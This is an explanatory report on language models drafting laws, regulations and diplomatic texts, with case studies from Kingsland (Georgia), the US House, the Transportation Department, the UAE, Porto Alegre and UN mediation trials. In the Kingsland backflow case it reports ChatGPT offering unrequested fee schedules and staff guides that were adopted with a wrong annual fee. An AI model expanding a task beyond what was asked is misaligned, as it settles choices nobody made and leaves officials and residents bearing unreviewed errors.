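# Language models as drafters of treaties, regulations and diplomatic texts

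## How binding texts are drafted, and where a language model enters

A language model is an AI system that is trained on large amounts of text and writes by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Legislators, ministries, regulators and diplomats now use these models to write and edit statutes, regulations, treaties and resolutions. These texts bind people and states, often for decades, and a court or foreign ministry may later have to decide what a single word means.

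The drafter is the person or office that turns a policy decision into legal or diplomatic wording. Drafters usually don't decide the policy. They work from drafting instructions, a statement of what the text should achieve. Much depends on what happens when the instructions don't cover a point.

### A statute

Britain's law on protecting public venues from terrorism was developed in a fairly ordinary way. A bomber killed 22 people at the Manchester Arena in 2017, and in June 2021 the chair of the public inquiry recommended legislation. According to the explanatory notes to the *Terrorism (Protection Of Premises) Act 2025* (2025), the government began a public consultation that July, published a draft in May 2023 for a House of Commons committee to examine, and consulted again in February 2024 on the duties of smaller venues.

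Ministers and their departments decide the policy of a bill like this, and the Office of the Parliamentary Counsel writes the clauses. Its 50 or so lawyers draft every government bill. Many countries have a similar office, whose lawyers are generally called legislative counsel. The UK Government's *Guide to Making Legislation* (2025) describes the process. A Cabinet committee agrees the policy. The department, often through its own lawyers, then sends drafting instructions, which must be much more detailed than a policy paper. For a new criminal offence, the drafter needs to know which acts to forbid, what state of mind the offender must have, the penalty, the defences and who has to prove what. Usually two drafters take each set of instructions, one to write and one to check. The first draft normally goes back to the department with a letter of questions, and the exchange continues until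 the text is settled. Another Cabinet committee clears the final version before a minister introduces it in Parliament.

The UK Government warns departments that a drafter who finds a gap in the instructions can either go back and ask, or carry on with a best guess and risk having to redo the work.

Much of the argument in this case was about the capacity at which the law would apply to premises. The 2023 draft set it at 100 people. The government raised it to 200 before introducing the bill in September 2024, to lighten the burden on businesses. Figen Murray, who campaigned for the law after her son Martyn Hett died in the bombing, told a Commons committee that the change would exclude about 100,000 premises (Parallel Parliament, *Terrorism (Protection of Premises) Bill (First sitting) Debate*, 2024). In the House of Lords version of the UK Parliament's *Terrorism (Protection of Premises)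 Bill*, a building qualified if one could reasonably expect that "from time to time 200 or more individuals may be present".

Members of the Lords tried to change both the number and the frequency in that phrase. One proposed 500 in place of 200, and the House refused. Another proposed "not less than once a month" in place of "from time to time", then withdrew the amendment. The Lords did swap "invitations" for "tickets" in the clause on public events. Anyone in Parliament could propose words, but the government mostly decided which ones went in. A minister had tabled all but one of the thirteen Lords amendments listed in Parallel Parliament's *Terrorism (Protection of Premises) Act 2024-26* (2025). The bill became law on 3 April 2025.

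### A regulation

Ministers can later change some of the figures in that Act by regulation. A regulation is a binding rule that an executive agency makes under powers given by statute, so its drafters work within limits set by that statute. In this case, the Lords added a duty for ministers to consult before using the power.

The United States has a more public procedure for federal regulations. An agency's staff write a proposed rule and its lawyers check it. The White House budget office also reviews the more important rules. The agency then publishes the proposal in the Federal Register, the government's official daily. According to training slides from FDLP, the federal programme that supplies government documents to libraries, the agency gives either its proposed wording or a description of what it has in mind, and invites public comment. After reading the comments, the agency makes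 any changes it chooses and publishes a final rule. Outsiders can argue for different wording, but only the agency can adopt it, although a court may later strike the rule down.

A final rule has a preamble, which gives the agency's reasons, and a codified text, which is the binding part. Every final rule must have a preamble, but it "doesn't contain any regulatory text", as Vincent explained in an email about a rule that incorporates outside documents by reference (*The role of a preamble in an IBR*, 2013). *1 C.F.R. Subpart A*, part of the Code of Federal Regulations, requires agencies to draft the codified text as an amendment to the Code, the standing collection of federal rules, and to state precisely how the new provisions relate to the old ones. Agencies follow the Office of the Federal Register's *Document Drafting Handbook* (2018) for the layout of these documents.

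Suppose an agency wants to license fireworks sellers. In the preamble it would describe the injuries, answer the retailers who objected and explain why it preferred licences to a ban. The codified text might be one sentence forbidding anyone to sell fireworks without a licence. If a model invents an injury study for the preamble, the agency has a bad justification that an opponent can challenge in court. If the model writes "sell or store" in the codified text where the agency meant "sell", anyone who stores fireworks without a licence is breaking the law until somebody notices the error and amends the text.

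### A treaty

Delegations negotiating a treaty submit proposals, a chair and a secretariat assemble them, and any participating government can object to any word. Negotiators of the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, reduced over 430 pages of written proposals to a final text of 25 pages, according to *Texts*, a chapter in a book on the organisation of global negotiations.

Negotiators mark their disagreements with square brackets, which enclose either disputed words or alternative wordings, as the news service SUNS (1990) explained during that year's trade talks. The draft for the 2015 Paris climate conference offered "[Taking account of]" and "[Taking full account of]" the needs of vulnerable countries. *It's all in the brackets*, a commentary from the London barristers' chambers 6 Pump Court, finds little legal difference between the two, and finds the bracketed word "universal"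 entirely redundant in a sentence that already called for action "by all". That may well be right legally, but the brackets mean that the delegations had not agreed on the word, and an editor who deleted it for tidiness would have settled the matter in favour of whoever wanted it out.

Delegates remove brackets a layer at a time. Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported a session on the text of a UN conference in which they removed the outer brackets from a passage on international judicial bodies but kept the inner ones around "foreign occupation". Whatever officials can't settle goes up to ministers. Zwick, in *Negotiators Complete New Draft Text*, described the Paris draft as still "heavily bracketed" shortly before it went to ministers. The conference adopted the Paris Agreement that December, and each state then decided through its own procedures whether to join.

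When there are many rival drafts, the chair may propose a single negotiating text for everyone to work from. InforMEA's *Chair's text*, an entry in a UN glossary, describes a similar document, a proposal by the presiding officer to help a meeting reach consensus. Writing the text gives the chair influence because everyone else's objections then start from the chair's words. Chairs are usually careful to explain what they did. In the WTO's *Excerpts from the speaking notes of the Chair of the Negotiating Group* (2020), Ambassador Santiago Wills sorted the changes in a revised draft into matters of substance that he could clarify or narrow, empty placeholders for which he could now propose wording, and technical corrections. A chair can also indicate that nothing in a text has been agreed. In testimony on openparliament.ca (2008), a Canadian finance official told parliamentarians that one trade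 text was issued with a single pair of brackets around all of it.

### Resolution 242 and constructive ambiguity

Some agreements depend on leaving a word out. In June 1967 Israel captured territory from Egypt, Jordan and Syria, and that November the UN Security Council unanimously adopted *Resolution 242 (1967)* on the conflict. A resolution is not a treaty, but states negotiate it word by word in much the same way. The English text calls for "Withdrawal of Israel armed forces from territories occupied in the recent conflict", with no "the" or "all" before "territories". The French text has "des territoires occupés", and "des" here means "from the", which points to all of the territories.

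The delegates knew that the wording could be read in more than one way. At the UN Security Council's *1382nd Meeting* (1967), India's representative said before the vote that, on India's understanding, the draft committed the Council to withdrawal from all the territories. Lord Caradon, the British sponsor, answered that only the resolution itself would be binding. He called its wording clear but granted that everyone had their own interpretation of it. After the vote, Israel's foreign minister, Abba Eban, told India not to read into the text words that the negotiators had deliberately left out "in order to be non-prejudicial to the negotiating position of all parties". France's representative found no ambiguity in the French text, which he described as equally authentic.

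This is constructive ambiguity, wording left open on purpose so that parties who disagree can all accept it. Caradon and Eban later contributed to a volume on the resolution subtitled *A Case Study in Diplomatic Ambiguity*, which is cited in *Security Council Resolution 242 at Twenty-Five*. The wording won a unanimous vote but led to a dispute over its meaning that continues today. Lynk argues in *Conceived in Law* that international law, read properly, resolves the ambiguity about withdrawal. A chapter published by JCFA, an Israeli research centre, makes the opposing case that the resolution does not call on Israel to leave all the territories. Lawyers on both sides consult the preparatory record of drafts and minutes, which the rules of treaty interpretation allow in some cases.

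Clear wording is normally a virtue, and British departments ask their drafters for it. But an editor who had supplied the missing "the" in November 1967 would have improved the English and quite possibly lost the vote. A reader who doesn't know the negotiation can't tell from the clause alone whether its vagueness is a mistake or deliberate.

### How a language model produces a draft

A model's ability to draft comes from training, which has roughly two stages. The developer first has the model predict each next word, or piece of a word, in an enormous collection of text that includes statutes, treaties and contracts. After each batch, software adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the right continuation a little more likely. This is how a model learns to produce text that looks like a definitions clause or a recital. The developer then trains it further to follow instructions, rewarding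 answers that human raters or automatic graders score highly. Habits of style, such as a tendency to give finished, confident-looking answers, come largely from this second stage.

When an official asks for a draft, the model works from the standing instructions of the company that supplies the product, the official's own instructions, and any documents the official has attached or the system has retrieved, such as the existing Act or a foreign law. It computes a probability for every possible next word. The system picks a word, usually one of the more likely ones, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation with the longer text. Many current systems also search databases and revise their own drafts over several rounds, but each round uses the same procedure.

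Suppose the official asks for a clause obliging "large venues" to prepare for a terrorist attack, without saying how large. The model could set the threshold at 100, 200 or 500, leave empty brackets, or stop and ask. A sensible official will tell it to leave brackets or ask, but that only deals with the gaps people can see. The wording also determines whether a venue's size depends on its capacity or on the crowd one can reasonably expect, whether that crowd has to come once a month or from time to time, and whether the owner must do everything possible or only what is reasonably practicable. Nearly every sentence of a law contains choices like these. No instructions cover them all, and a model that stopped to ask about each one would never finish the draft. So the model always fills gaps, because its wording settles questions that nobody put to it.

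Human drafters also fill gaps, with what the British guidance calls a "best guess". But a parliamentary drafter also sends the letter of questions, has a colleague check the draft, and can explain a week later why the clause reads as it does. A model will list its assumptions on request, and the list may be useful, but it is more generated text rather than a record of the choices as the model made them.

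These choices are not random, because a model has dispositions, which are stable tendencies to prefer certain wordings, positions or omissions when the instructions leave the choice open. For example, a model might favour criminal penalties over civil ones when nobody specifies which to use. Hallucination is a different fault, in which the model presents a false statement as fact, such as by citing a law that does not exist. A checker can catch a hallucinated statute by looking it up, but can't catch a disposition this way, because the clause it produces may be legally sound even though nobody chose it.

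### Six uses

A text is AI-drafted if a model wrote most of the wording, and AI-assisted if a person wrote it with a model's help. Officials use models for at least six kinds of work within these two categories, and a model's success at one kind is weak evidence that it will succeed at another.

- Full draft. The model turns drafting instructions into a complete clause, bill or article, so it fills more gaps here than anywhere else.
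- Revision. A person has written the text and wants it shorter, clearer or more consistent. The thing to watch for is a change of style that is also a change of law, "may" becoming "must" for instance.
- Adaptation of another jurisdiction's text. The model fits a foreign law to local courts, agencies and terms. People did this by hand long before, and treaty negotiators copy from earlier treaties as a matter of course, but a borrowed clause can refer to a power or a remedy that the new country doesn't have.
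- Translation. Where two language versions are equally authentic, the translator is writing law, as the French "des" shows.
- Comparison. The model lists what changed between two drafts, or where a bill conflicts with existing statutes. It writes none of the binding words, though a difference missing from the list may go through unread.
- Preparation for negotiation. A delegation has the model summarise the other side's past positions, guess at its objections or suggest fallback wording. The output may never leave the delegation's own files, which makes this use the hardest to observe from outside.

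## Case reports from legislatures, ministries and city halls

### Kingsland, Georgia

The best-documented case of an official drafting law with a language model comes from Kingsland, a city of about 20,000 people in south-east Georgia. Steven Hsieh, a reporter, filed more than 150 public records requests and got few answers, but Kingsland's city manager, Lee Spell, gave him an export of 1,974 ChatGPT sessions from November 2023 to September 2026. Transformer's *Rewrite this as a new ordinance* is based on those sessions.

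Spell had a free ChatGPT account. OpenAI limits free users' choice of models and usually keeps its most advanced reasoning models for paying customers, so the Kingsland record probably understates what the best models of the time could do. It does show what a busy official used. Spell often does work that would otherwise go to an in-house lawyer, a grant writer or a communications officer. He told Hsieh that handing the grunt work to ChatGPT let him "get out in the field" and help manage construction projects.

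In December 2025 Spell gave ChatGPT some data center rules proposed by DeKalb County, a much larger place in the Atlanta area, and asked it to rewrite them for Kingsland. ChatGPT produced most of the resulting ordinance, according to Raw Story's *'Reword this without sound like we broke the law'* (2026), which summarizes Hsieh's findings.

Planners commonly draft zoning provisions by fitting them into the structure of their own existing rules or a neighbour's. The American Planning Association's *Spotlight on Zoning Practice* compares this to Mad Libs, the fill-in-the-blanks word game. The first draft is mostly about syntax, while the standards themselves, such as how far a building must stand from the nearest house, should ideally come from a planning process in which the public takes part. The same piece describes experiments in which a planner, Wright, got ChatGPT to reproduce the syntax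 of a zoning ordinance by giving it sufficiently detailed prompts, so a model could do this part of the drafting fairly early on.

DeKalb's proposal was still being reviewed and revised when Spell copied it. DeKalb County (2026) lists the steps. In August 2025, three of the county's five community councils voted to defer the proposal and two voted to deny it. In October, one voted to approve it and four voted to defer it. The planning commission deferred it in September and approved it in November. Meanwhile, county planners worked on the text with their water department, the electricity company, a regional planning body, data center developers and the public. The county had a newer version out in January 2026.

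Kingsland's council passed its ordinance 3–0 on 9 March. Before the vote, one member praised the work and added that they didn't know who had written it.

News4JAX's *Kingsland to reconsider data center rules* (2026) describes a substantial regulation, with size categories from "minor" facilities to whole campuses, a special permit for major ones, a 500-foot setback from residential zones (300 feet in some cases), closed-loop cooling, day and night noise limits, and restrictions on testing generators. Most of it reads like a normal ordinance, but three things were wrong with it, or at least open to question.

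The ordinance restricted data centers of more than 100,000 square feet to light and heavy industrial zones, but Kingsland's code has no heavy industrial district. The phrase probably came from DeKalb's code, which does. The effect might have been small, since a developer could have applied for light industrial land. But if Kingsland ever created a heavy industrial district for another purpose, the ordinance would have allowed data centers there without anyone deciding that it should. Anyone comparing the draft with the city's list of districts would have found the mistake in a few minutes.

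The ordinance also let the city manager waive the closed-loop cooling requirement. Closed-loop systems reuse their water, so residents worried about water would care about this provision more than most. A waiver power may be sensible, but a council member reading the finished ordinance could not tell whether it came from DeKalb's text, from Spell or from the model. A member who knew that the city manager had prepared the text might have asked why it gave the city manager a new power.

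Kingsland also held no public hearing, which Georgia law requires before zoning decisions, though Spell maintains that the city may not have needed one. It would be a stretch to blame the model for this, because Georgia governments make the same kind of mistake without AI. Jones County rescinded its own data center ordinances in November 2025 after failing to advertise the changes far enough ahead, according to the state's public broadcaster, whose report didn't mention AI (GPB, 2025). The model did reduce the work needed to get a text ready for a vote. An outside lawyer hired to adapt the DeKalb rules might well have asked about the hearing date.

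Eleven days after the vote, a businessman, Kirk Tovey, asked the city to rezone nearly 700 acres for an industrial park that could include data centers. Spell learned about the missing hearing in April, at a meeting with Emily Floore of the environmental group St. Marys Riverkeeper. Later that day, while working on a follow-up email to Floore, he asked ChatGPT to reword something so that it didn't sound "like we broke the law". Most of the headlines used that line, though it concerned the email and not how he drafted the ordinance.

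The Current (2026), a local news site, reported that the commander of the nearby naval submarine base had made an unusual plea about the project and that Tovey had withdrawn the request. The surrounding county adopted a six-month moratorium on data centers. Spell apologised in a public notice for an "unintentional procedural oversight", and the city proposed suspending the ordinance for 90 days. Downing (2026), in *Georgia city manager used ChatGPT to draft a data center ordinance*, reports that the council later rescinded it.

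The city published its notice months before Hsieh's article came out. In it, the city said staff needed to re-examine how the ordinance fitted its zoning regulations and whether the city should have taken more steps before adopting it. Neither News4JAX nor The Current mentioned ChatGPT at that point. The city's criticism was therefore about zoning and procedure, and can't be attributed to hostility towards AI.

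The second Kingsland ordinance got less attention but is arguably more instructive. It dealt with backflow, which happens when dirty water runs from a building back into the public supply. ChatGPT offered to turn Spell's draft into a full ordinance, then to add a resolution setting fees, then to write a guide for staff, and each time Spell answered "yes". Two weeks later, the city adopted all three documents almost unchanged, according to Raw Story. The city's water superintendent later told Hsieh that customers should have had to pay the $25 registration fee once, not every year, and didn't recognise another of the fees.

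Spell knew what he wanted in the data center rules, and the model adapted it badly in places. For the backflow rules, the model proposed whole documents that he hadn't asked for. Chatbots often end a reply by offering to do more, and in Kingsland this led to a schedule of charges, though the same habit is harmless when someone is planning a holiday. Over a decade, an annual charge costs a customer ten times as much as a one-time charge of the same size.

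Spell responds that people review every ordinance. A manager did read the drafts and a council voted, but the water superintendent, who could see at once that the fee was wrong, was still disputing it after the city had adopted it. This kind of review depends on each page reaching someone who knows the subject, and people have little reason to circulate a package that looks clean and complete.

### The US House of Representatives

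Unlike Kingsland, members of the US House have an office that turns their ideas into bills, the Office of the Legislative Counsel. Parliamentary counsel do similar work for British ministers, but the US office serves hundreds of members rather than one government. The office is small by federal standards. Its head, Burke (2025), requested $18.4 million for the 2026 financial year in *Statement of Warren Burke, Legislative Counsel*.

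In August 2026 Owen Dahlkamp reported for Politico that congressional staff and outside groups were sending this office bills written with ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. He interviewed eight current and former officials who have worked with the office. *AI-drafted bills take longer to fix than to write* (Stan, 2026) gives the main finding, that the office's lawyers spend longer repairing an AI-drafted bill than they would drafting the same bill from scratch. This came from someone who had advised the office on the technology. Four congressional staffers involved in drafting said that AI use was becoming routine in the House. One called it "absolutely terrifying".

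This is plausible, because a finished-looking bill, unlike a one-page memo, mixes what the member decided with details the model filled in, which a lawyer may have to undo. Suppose a staffer wants a grant to help veterans buy hearing aids, and the model's bill contains its own definition of "veteran", although federal law already has a general one. The lawyer has to find out whether the member wanted a different group of people or whether nobody noticed, and then do the same for the income limit, the appeal process and the reporting deadline.

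Still, the evidence for such a strong claim is thin. One adviser made the comparison, and nobody seems to have timed it. Other outlets repeated the story within a day or so, including *AI-generated bills are reportedly causing problems in the Capitol* (Moon, 2026) and *Congressional Lawyers Buried Under AI-Generated Legislation* (Charles, 2026), but they only retold Politico's report. The lawyers also have no reason to complain about, or even notice, an AI-drafted bill that is well drafted.

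The office was already under strain. In testimony from March 2026 that Stan cites, Burke said that it had prepared 30,494 bills during the 2023–24 Congress, nearly three for every bill that members introduced, along with 21,484 amendments. Even with the 78 attorneys the office had in 2025, the bills alone would come to about 390 per attorney over two years. The number of attorneys had grown by 59% since the 2019–20 Congress, but their average experience had fallen by 22%, and 58% of them had served for less than ten years. Newer lawyers presumably take longer to repair a bad draft, whether a person or a model wrote it.

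AI could add to this load in two ways, which call for different remedies. If the drafts are bad, better models should help, and models have improved a great deal. But if a staffer can now produce a forty-page bill in the time it used to take to write a memo, better models could make things worse, because the lawyers will still have to check every page. The House could address the second problem by asking members to send the instructions along with the draft, so that the lawyers can start again from those when that is quicker.

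The House has people whose job is to find the mistakes before a bill goes any further, though this takes up their time. In Kingsland, the city had to deal with the mistakes after the vote.

### The Transportation Department

Agencies write most of the American rules that bind people day to day. ProPublica reported in January 2026 that one of them, the US Department of Transportation, planned to use Gemini, Google's language model, on a large scale to draft regulations. The department writes safety rules for aircraft, cars, trains and pipelines.

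Its general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, told staff that the aim was speed. According to meeting notes obtained by ProPublica, he said the department didn't need a perfect rule, or even a very good one, and that "good enough" would do. He wanted to get from an idea to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days. He thought Gemini should need no more than 20 minutes to produce a draft rule.

The department had shown staff how this might work at a demonstration the month before. The presenter suggested that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work of writing a regulation. Given a topic, it produced a document that looked like a notice of proposed rulemaking, which agencies publish to propose a regulation. But one staff member recalled that the document seemed to lack the codified text, which is the legally binding part.

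It was only a demonstration, and the presenter could presumably have prompted Gemini for the missing part. But the omission matters for interpreting the 80% to 90% figure. The preamble to a rule is often many times longer than the codified text, so a model that wrote only the preamble might well produce 90% of the words while leaving out the definitions, thresholds and exceptions, on which the agency's engineers and lawyers spend much of their time. The preamble also matters because it contains the reasons the agency is legally required to give. If Gemini writes those reasons after someone has picked the topic, the agency may publish a justification that played no part in its decision.

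Staff told ProPublica that they worried about errors in rules meant to prevent crashes. One said the department had already used AI on an aviation rule it had not yet published. That rule would be a much better test than the demonstration, because airlines, pilots and manufacturers scrutinize the wording of published proposals in public comments.

"Good enough" can be a reasonable standard, because agencies can take years to finish a rule and an outdated safety rule also hurts people. Whether the time saved justifies a weaker draft depends on which stage the model shortens. Typing up the notice takes a small part of those years. Much of the time goes to gathering evidence, settling disputes inside the government and answering comments, and a 20-minute draft doesn't shorten any of that unless officials decide to do less of it.

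### The United Arab Emirates

The United Arab Emirates has the most ambitious plan. In April 2025 its cabinet approved a Regulatory Intelligence Office, which is to build a single map of federal and local laws and connect it to court judgments, administrative procedures and public services. An AI system would then track how the laws work in practice and regularly suggest amendments. Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, the country's prime minister and the ruler of Dubai, said this would make lawmaking faster and more precise. The government expected it to speed up the process by as much as 70%.

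The 70% figure, widely repeated in news reports, was a target rather than a finding. The government announced it at the launch, before the office could have had any results. It is also unclear what the figure refers to. A 70% cut in the time needed to write a first draft would be unremarkable for a language model, but the same cut in the time between a policy decision and a law in force would be extraordinary, because ministries and consultees would also have to become much quicker, or the government would have to stop waiting for them.

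To show a result rather than a target, the office would have to publish how long comparable laws took before and after, and how many of the new ones needed correcting within a year or two. The number of corrections matters more, because a government that legislates by decree can pass laws as fast as it likes and has no elected opposition to find the mistakes.

The plan's proposed map, which links each statute to the judgments interpreting it, looks more promising than the headline figure. It would show drafters where the courts had found a clause unworkable. This is comparison, in the terms used earlier, and a person can check each link. The suggested amendments are more of a concern, because a system that chooses which laws to propose changing influences the government's agenda before anyone has written drafting instructions.

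### Porto Alegre

In 2023 Ramiro Rosário, a city councilman in Porto Alegre, in southern Brazil, asked ChatGPT to write a proposal to stop the city charging residents for replacing stolen water meters. *Brazilian city enacts an ordinance secretly written by a surprising new staffer* (Jeantet and Savarese, 2023) reports that he submitted the result unchanged and did not tell his colleagues where it came from. The council passed it. Rosário revealed its origin at the end of November, and it appeared to be the first legislation in Brazil written entirely by AI.

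Jeantet and Savarese put the vote in the week before the announcement, but a caption in another version of the same Associated Press story, *Brazilian city enacts law that was secretly written by ChatGPT* (2023), puts it in October.

People objected to the secrecy much more than to the ordinance. The measure was short and popular and had one simple purpose, so it was among the easiest kinds of law to draft. The case showed that a 2023 chatbot could write a passable local law and that a council would pass it without noticing how it was written, but it is very little evidence that a chatbot could draft a tax code.

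Kingsland is the better guide to how officials will normally use these systems, because Spell was just trying to get through his work, while Rosário set out to make a point and chose an ordinance that suited it.

### The case for using models

Whole countries have a more severe version of Spell's workload problem. The Commonwealth has 56 members, most of them former British territories, and 33 of them are small states. Many of these small states have only a handful of legislative counsel, and the Commonwealth's law ministers have worried about the shortage for decades. Drafters take years to train and can then often earn more in private practice or abroad.

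A small island state needs nearly as many kinds of law as a large country. It has to regulate banks, fisheries, medicines and data protection, and every treaty it joins may require a new statute. If it has three drafters and one falls ill, bills are delayed. Sometimes the government copies a foreign act nearly whole and ends up with provisions that don't fit the country, like Kingsland's heavy industrial district.

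A small state that lacks drafters must often choose between a two-year delay and a consultant who flies in for a fortnight. A model working alone in 2026 may look like a poor choice compared with an experienced drafter who has enough time, but one that adapts the foreign act and lists every reference to a body that doesn't exist locally would improve on either option. However, places with few drafters also have few people who can check a draft, so those that would gain the most from a model are the least able to find its mistakes.

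The security technologist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders argued in a 2025 piece about the Emirati plan that AI-written law is neither new nor necessarily bad. Legislators seldom write their own bills and instead rely on staff, government lawyers and quite often lobbyists. A model under a legislator's direction could reduce that dependence. Schneier and Sanders also expect models to make long, detailed statutes easier to write. Congress often legislates in general terms and leaves an agency to fill in the rest, partly because it lacks the staff to do otherwise. More detailed statutes would therefore move some power from the executive back to elected legislators.

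The argument about lobbyists is good but incomplete. An under-staffed legislator who accepts a free draft from an industry group also accepts the industry's choices, and a chatbot's draft isn't obviously worse. But everyone can guess what an oil company wants from an energy bill, and an opponent will read the draft with that in mind. The bias in a model's draft of a given clause is much harder to guess. As for the argument about detail, a longer statute moves power to Congress only if somebody there knows what is in it, and the House lawyers are already short of time to check the bills they get.

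The work seems to have gone well in San Francisco. The city's codes and resolutions run to nearly 16 million words and had accumulated many requirements for departments to write reports. The city worked with Stanford's RegLab, which used an AI tool to search the whole text for these requirements. The lawyers then asked the departments which reports were obsolete or duplicated others. According to the San Francisco City Attorney's Office's *City Attorney introduces legislation to modernize municipal code with technology*, the resulting ordinance proposed deleting or consolidating 174 of them.

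No one could sensibly have asked a person to read 16 million words for this, so the work wouldn't have been done without the tool. The task was also fairly safe. If the tool wrongly flagged a requirement, the department would say so, and if it missed one, a useless report would survive for another year. The account comes from the office that ran the project, which naturally presents it as a success. Even so, the division of labour is easy to copy. The tool found the provisions, and people who knew the departments decided what to do about them. Kingsland reversed these roles for its backflow fees.

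Vendors now sell this kind of help to governments that couldn't build it themselves. Roger Lin's company Legislaide launched in 2023 with a research and drafting tool for local governments. It has since added a free database of ordinances that users can search by meaning as well as by exact words. Lin told Government Technology that how a law is written depends on research, and that such work has traditionally needed "a sophisticated attorney". A tool that shows a city manager how ten other cities set a backflow fee could well have prevented the mistake over the $25. It would not fix a missing hearing, and a city that accepts the first plausible result will still make mistakes, even with a good database.

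### How cases come to light

How each of these cases became public affects what we can conclude from it. Spell gave Hsieh the Kingsland logs, but most of the people Hsieh asked did not hand theirs over, so Spell looks worse than officials who refused and may have done the same or worse. Politico's sources were people who deal with faulty drafts, while ProPublica had meeting notes and worried staff. The Emirati government and the San Francisco lawyers announced their own projects, and Rosário waited until his ordinance had passed to go public.

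Reporters have nothing to write about when a ministry's lawyers use a model to tidy up definitions, check the result properly and publish a sound regulation. There may be thousands of such texts. Even the Kingsland export, which covers nearly three years of one man's work, reached readers mainly through two ordinances that went wrong, though its 1,974 sessions must include a good deal of routine help that nobody would object to.

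Cases like these can't give a failure rate, since nobody knows how many AI-drafted texts there are. They are better evidence of how failures happen. One clear example, the heavy industrial district, is enough to show that a foreign term can survive adaptation, a manager's reading and a council vote.

Some of the cases that remain hidden may be failures, though. Kingsland's data center ordinance came under scrutiny because a developer wanted 700 acres and a submarine base was nearby. Nothing similar drew attention to the backflow fee. If Hsieh had not shown it to the water superintendent, residents might have kept paying $25 a year, and the ordinance would have looked like a success.

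## Diplomats and negotiators: reported use and trials of jointly drafted text

Most of what outsiders know about diplomats' use of language models comes from the diplomats themselves, because foreign ministries keep negotiating files closed, often for decades. By contrast, reporters can request an American city's chat logs under public records laws.

### What diplomats have said

On 27 November 2026, Kirill Dmitriev, President Vladimir Putin's envoy for investment and economic cooperation with foreign countries, gave journalists an unusually direct account of how a model can help draft an agreement. According to ПРАЙМ's *ИИ помогает готовиться к международным переговорам, заявил Дмитриев* (2026), he said that one can load data into a model, ask what an agreement, such as a diplomatic one, would look like, and then ask how to make it better reflect the Russian position. АПН's *Искусственный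 интеллект помогает формулировать российскую позицию в дипломатических переговорах* (2026), which links to the state news agency TASS, gives a fuller quotation in which Dmitriev also asks for the text to resolve Russia's concerns. He added that people must always check the results.

The first question may matter more than the second, although only the second is openly partisan. When a model sketches an agreement from scratch, it determines which subjects the agreement covers, in what order, and whether a body will hear disputes. The request to favour Russia then adjusts a text whose outline nobody chose. A chair who writes the single negotiating text has the same kind of influence as the model.

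Dmitriev didn't name an agreement, and he described what one can do with a model rather than something he had done. The Ukrainian outlet 24 Канал, in *Переговорщик Путина Дмитриев заявил, что консультируется с ИИ по поводу мирного соглашения* (2026), took him to mean drafts of a peace deal with Ukraine. The words that АПН quotes don't mention Ukraine, though the guess is natural because he has negotiated on the war. He also had an audience to please at AI Journey, a conference run by Sberbank, which develops Russian models. He promised there that such models could help prepare a "geopolitical breakthrough".

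It isn't clear which model he had in mind either. Two days earlier, according to Life.ru's *Дмитриев допустил использование российских нейросетей на переговорах* (2026), he had cited a conversation in which Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, ranked Russia first in the world for the availability of energy for AI. That kind of question is harmless, but asking a foreign chatbot where to yield in a draft treaty would put a delegation's fallback positions on a foreign company's servers.

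In the other Russian account, Kirill Logvinov, who heads the foreign ministry's department for international organisations, told TASS that the UN Secretariat, the organisation's permanent staff, already uses AI. *Секретариат ООН уже использует нейросети в своей работе, рассказали в МИД РФ* (Верпета, 2026) reports that he listed translation, short summaries of meetings, writing and editing working papers, a first analysis of documents, and searching for information. He qualified this with "as far as we know". Russia receives the Secretariat's papers but doesn't run the office, so he was describing its work as an informed outsider.

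Most items on the list have little to do with binding text. Member states negotiate resolutions, and Logvinov didn't say that the Secretariat uses a model to write them. Translation is the exception. The UN works in six official languages, and a translation can affect how a resolution is interpreted, as the French text of Resolution 242 showed.

Neither man named an adopted treaty or resolution that a model had drafted, though Kingsland and Porto Alegre both have ordinances that a model mostly wrote. This is weak evidence that no such treaty or resolution exists, because a delegation can submit a model's paragraph as its own proposal, and once twenty governments have amended it, probably nobody could trace it to the model.

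The UN's use of a related kind of system is better documented. Konya, Thorburn and colleagues (2025), in *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground*, count more than 60 online "collective dialogues" that the UN has run since 2020, in Yemen, Iraq, Haiti and elsewhere. Participants type answers to a question and vote on some of each other's answers, and software estimates how they would have voted on the rest. Stephanie Williams used one in Libya during ceasefire negotiations. A mediator can learn from these dialogues what people would accept, but still has to write the text.

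### The Habermas Machine

In some trials the model does write the text, on behalf of people who disagree. The best known is the "Habermas Machine", which a Google DeepMind team named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, describe it as a caucus mediator, one who meets each side privately before proposing something to everybody. It works on one question at a time, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16:

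1. Each member of a small group, usually five people, privately writes a short opinion. The average was 65 words.
2. A language model reads all the opinions and writes many candidate group statements, for instance 32.
3. A second model predicts, from each person's opinion, how that person would rank the candidates.
4. Software combines the predicted rankings as if they were ballots and picks the best-placed statements.
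5. The participants rank those statements themselves, and the winner goes back to them for written criticism.
6. The system writes and ranks a new set of statements in the light of the criticism, the participants rank these too, and finally they choose between the first winner and the revised one.

The simulated election in steps 3 and 4 distinguishes the system from an ordinary chatbot, which would write only one compromise. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) report in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that when the team removed parts of the system to see what each contributed, the election did most to produce statements that people endorsed. Many of the candidate statements are near-duplicates. If the software counted only first choices, two almost identical statements would split their supporters, and both could lose to a third that fewer people liked. The team therefore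 used a voting rule under which near-duplicates don't reduce each other's chances of winning.

The experiments, some of them from spring 2023, involved 5,734 people in the UK. To compare the machine with human mediators, the team formed 75 groups of six, trained one member of each as the mediator, and promised that person a generous bonus for every statement of theirs the group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human mediator's 56% of the time.

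The result is clear but modest. The human mediators were members of the public who did the job for an hour. They had no round of criticism, so the study compared first drafts. The machine's statements were longer, at 126 words against 105, though people still agreed with them more after the team allowed for length. Outside judges found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but saw no significant difference in whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view.

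The round of criticism helped more. Between 64% and 68% of participants, depending on the experiment, preferred the revised statement to the first one. To test whether people just liked a text better after working on it, the team ran another experiment in which everyone wrote criticisms but the system saw them only some of the time. Participants ranked the statements higher when the system had seen their criticisms.

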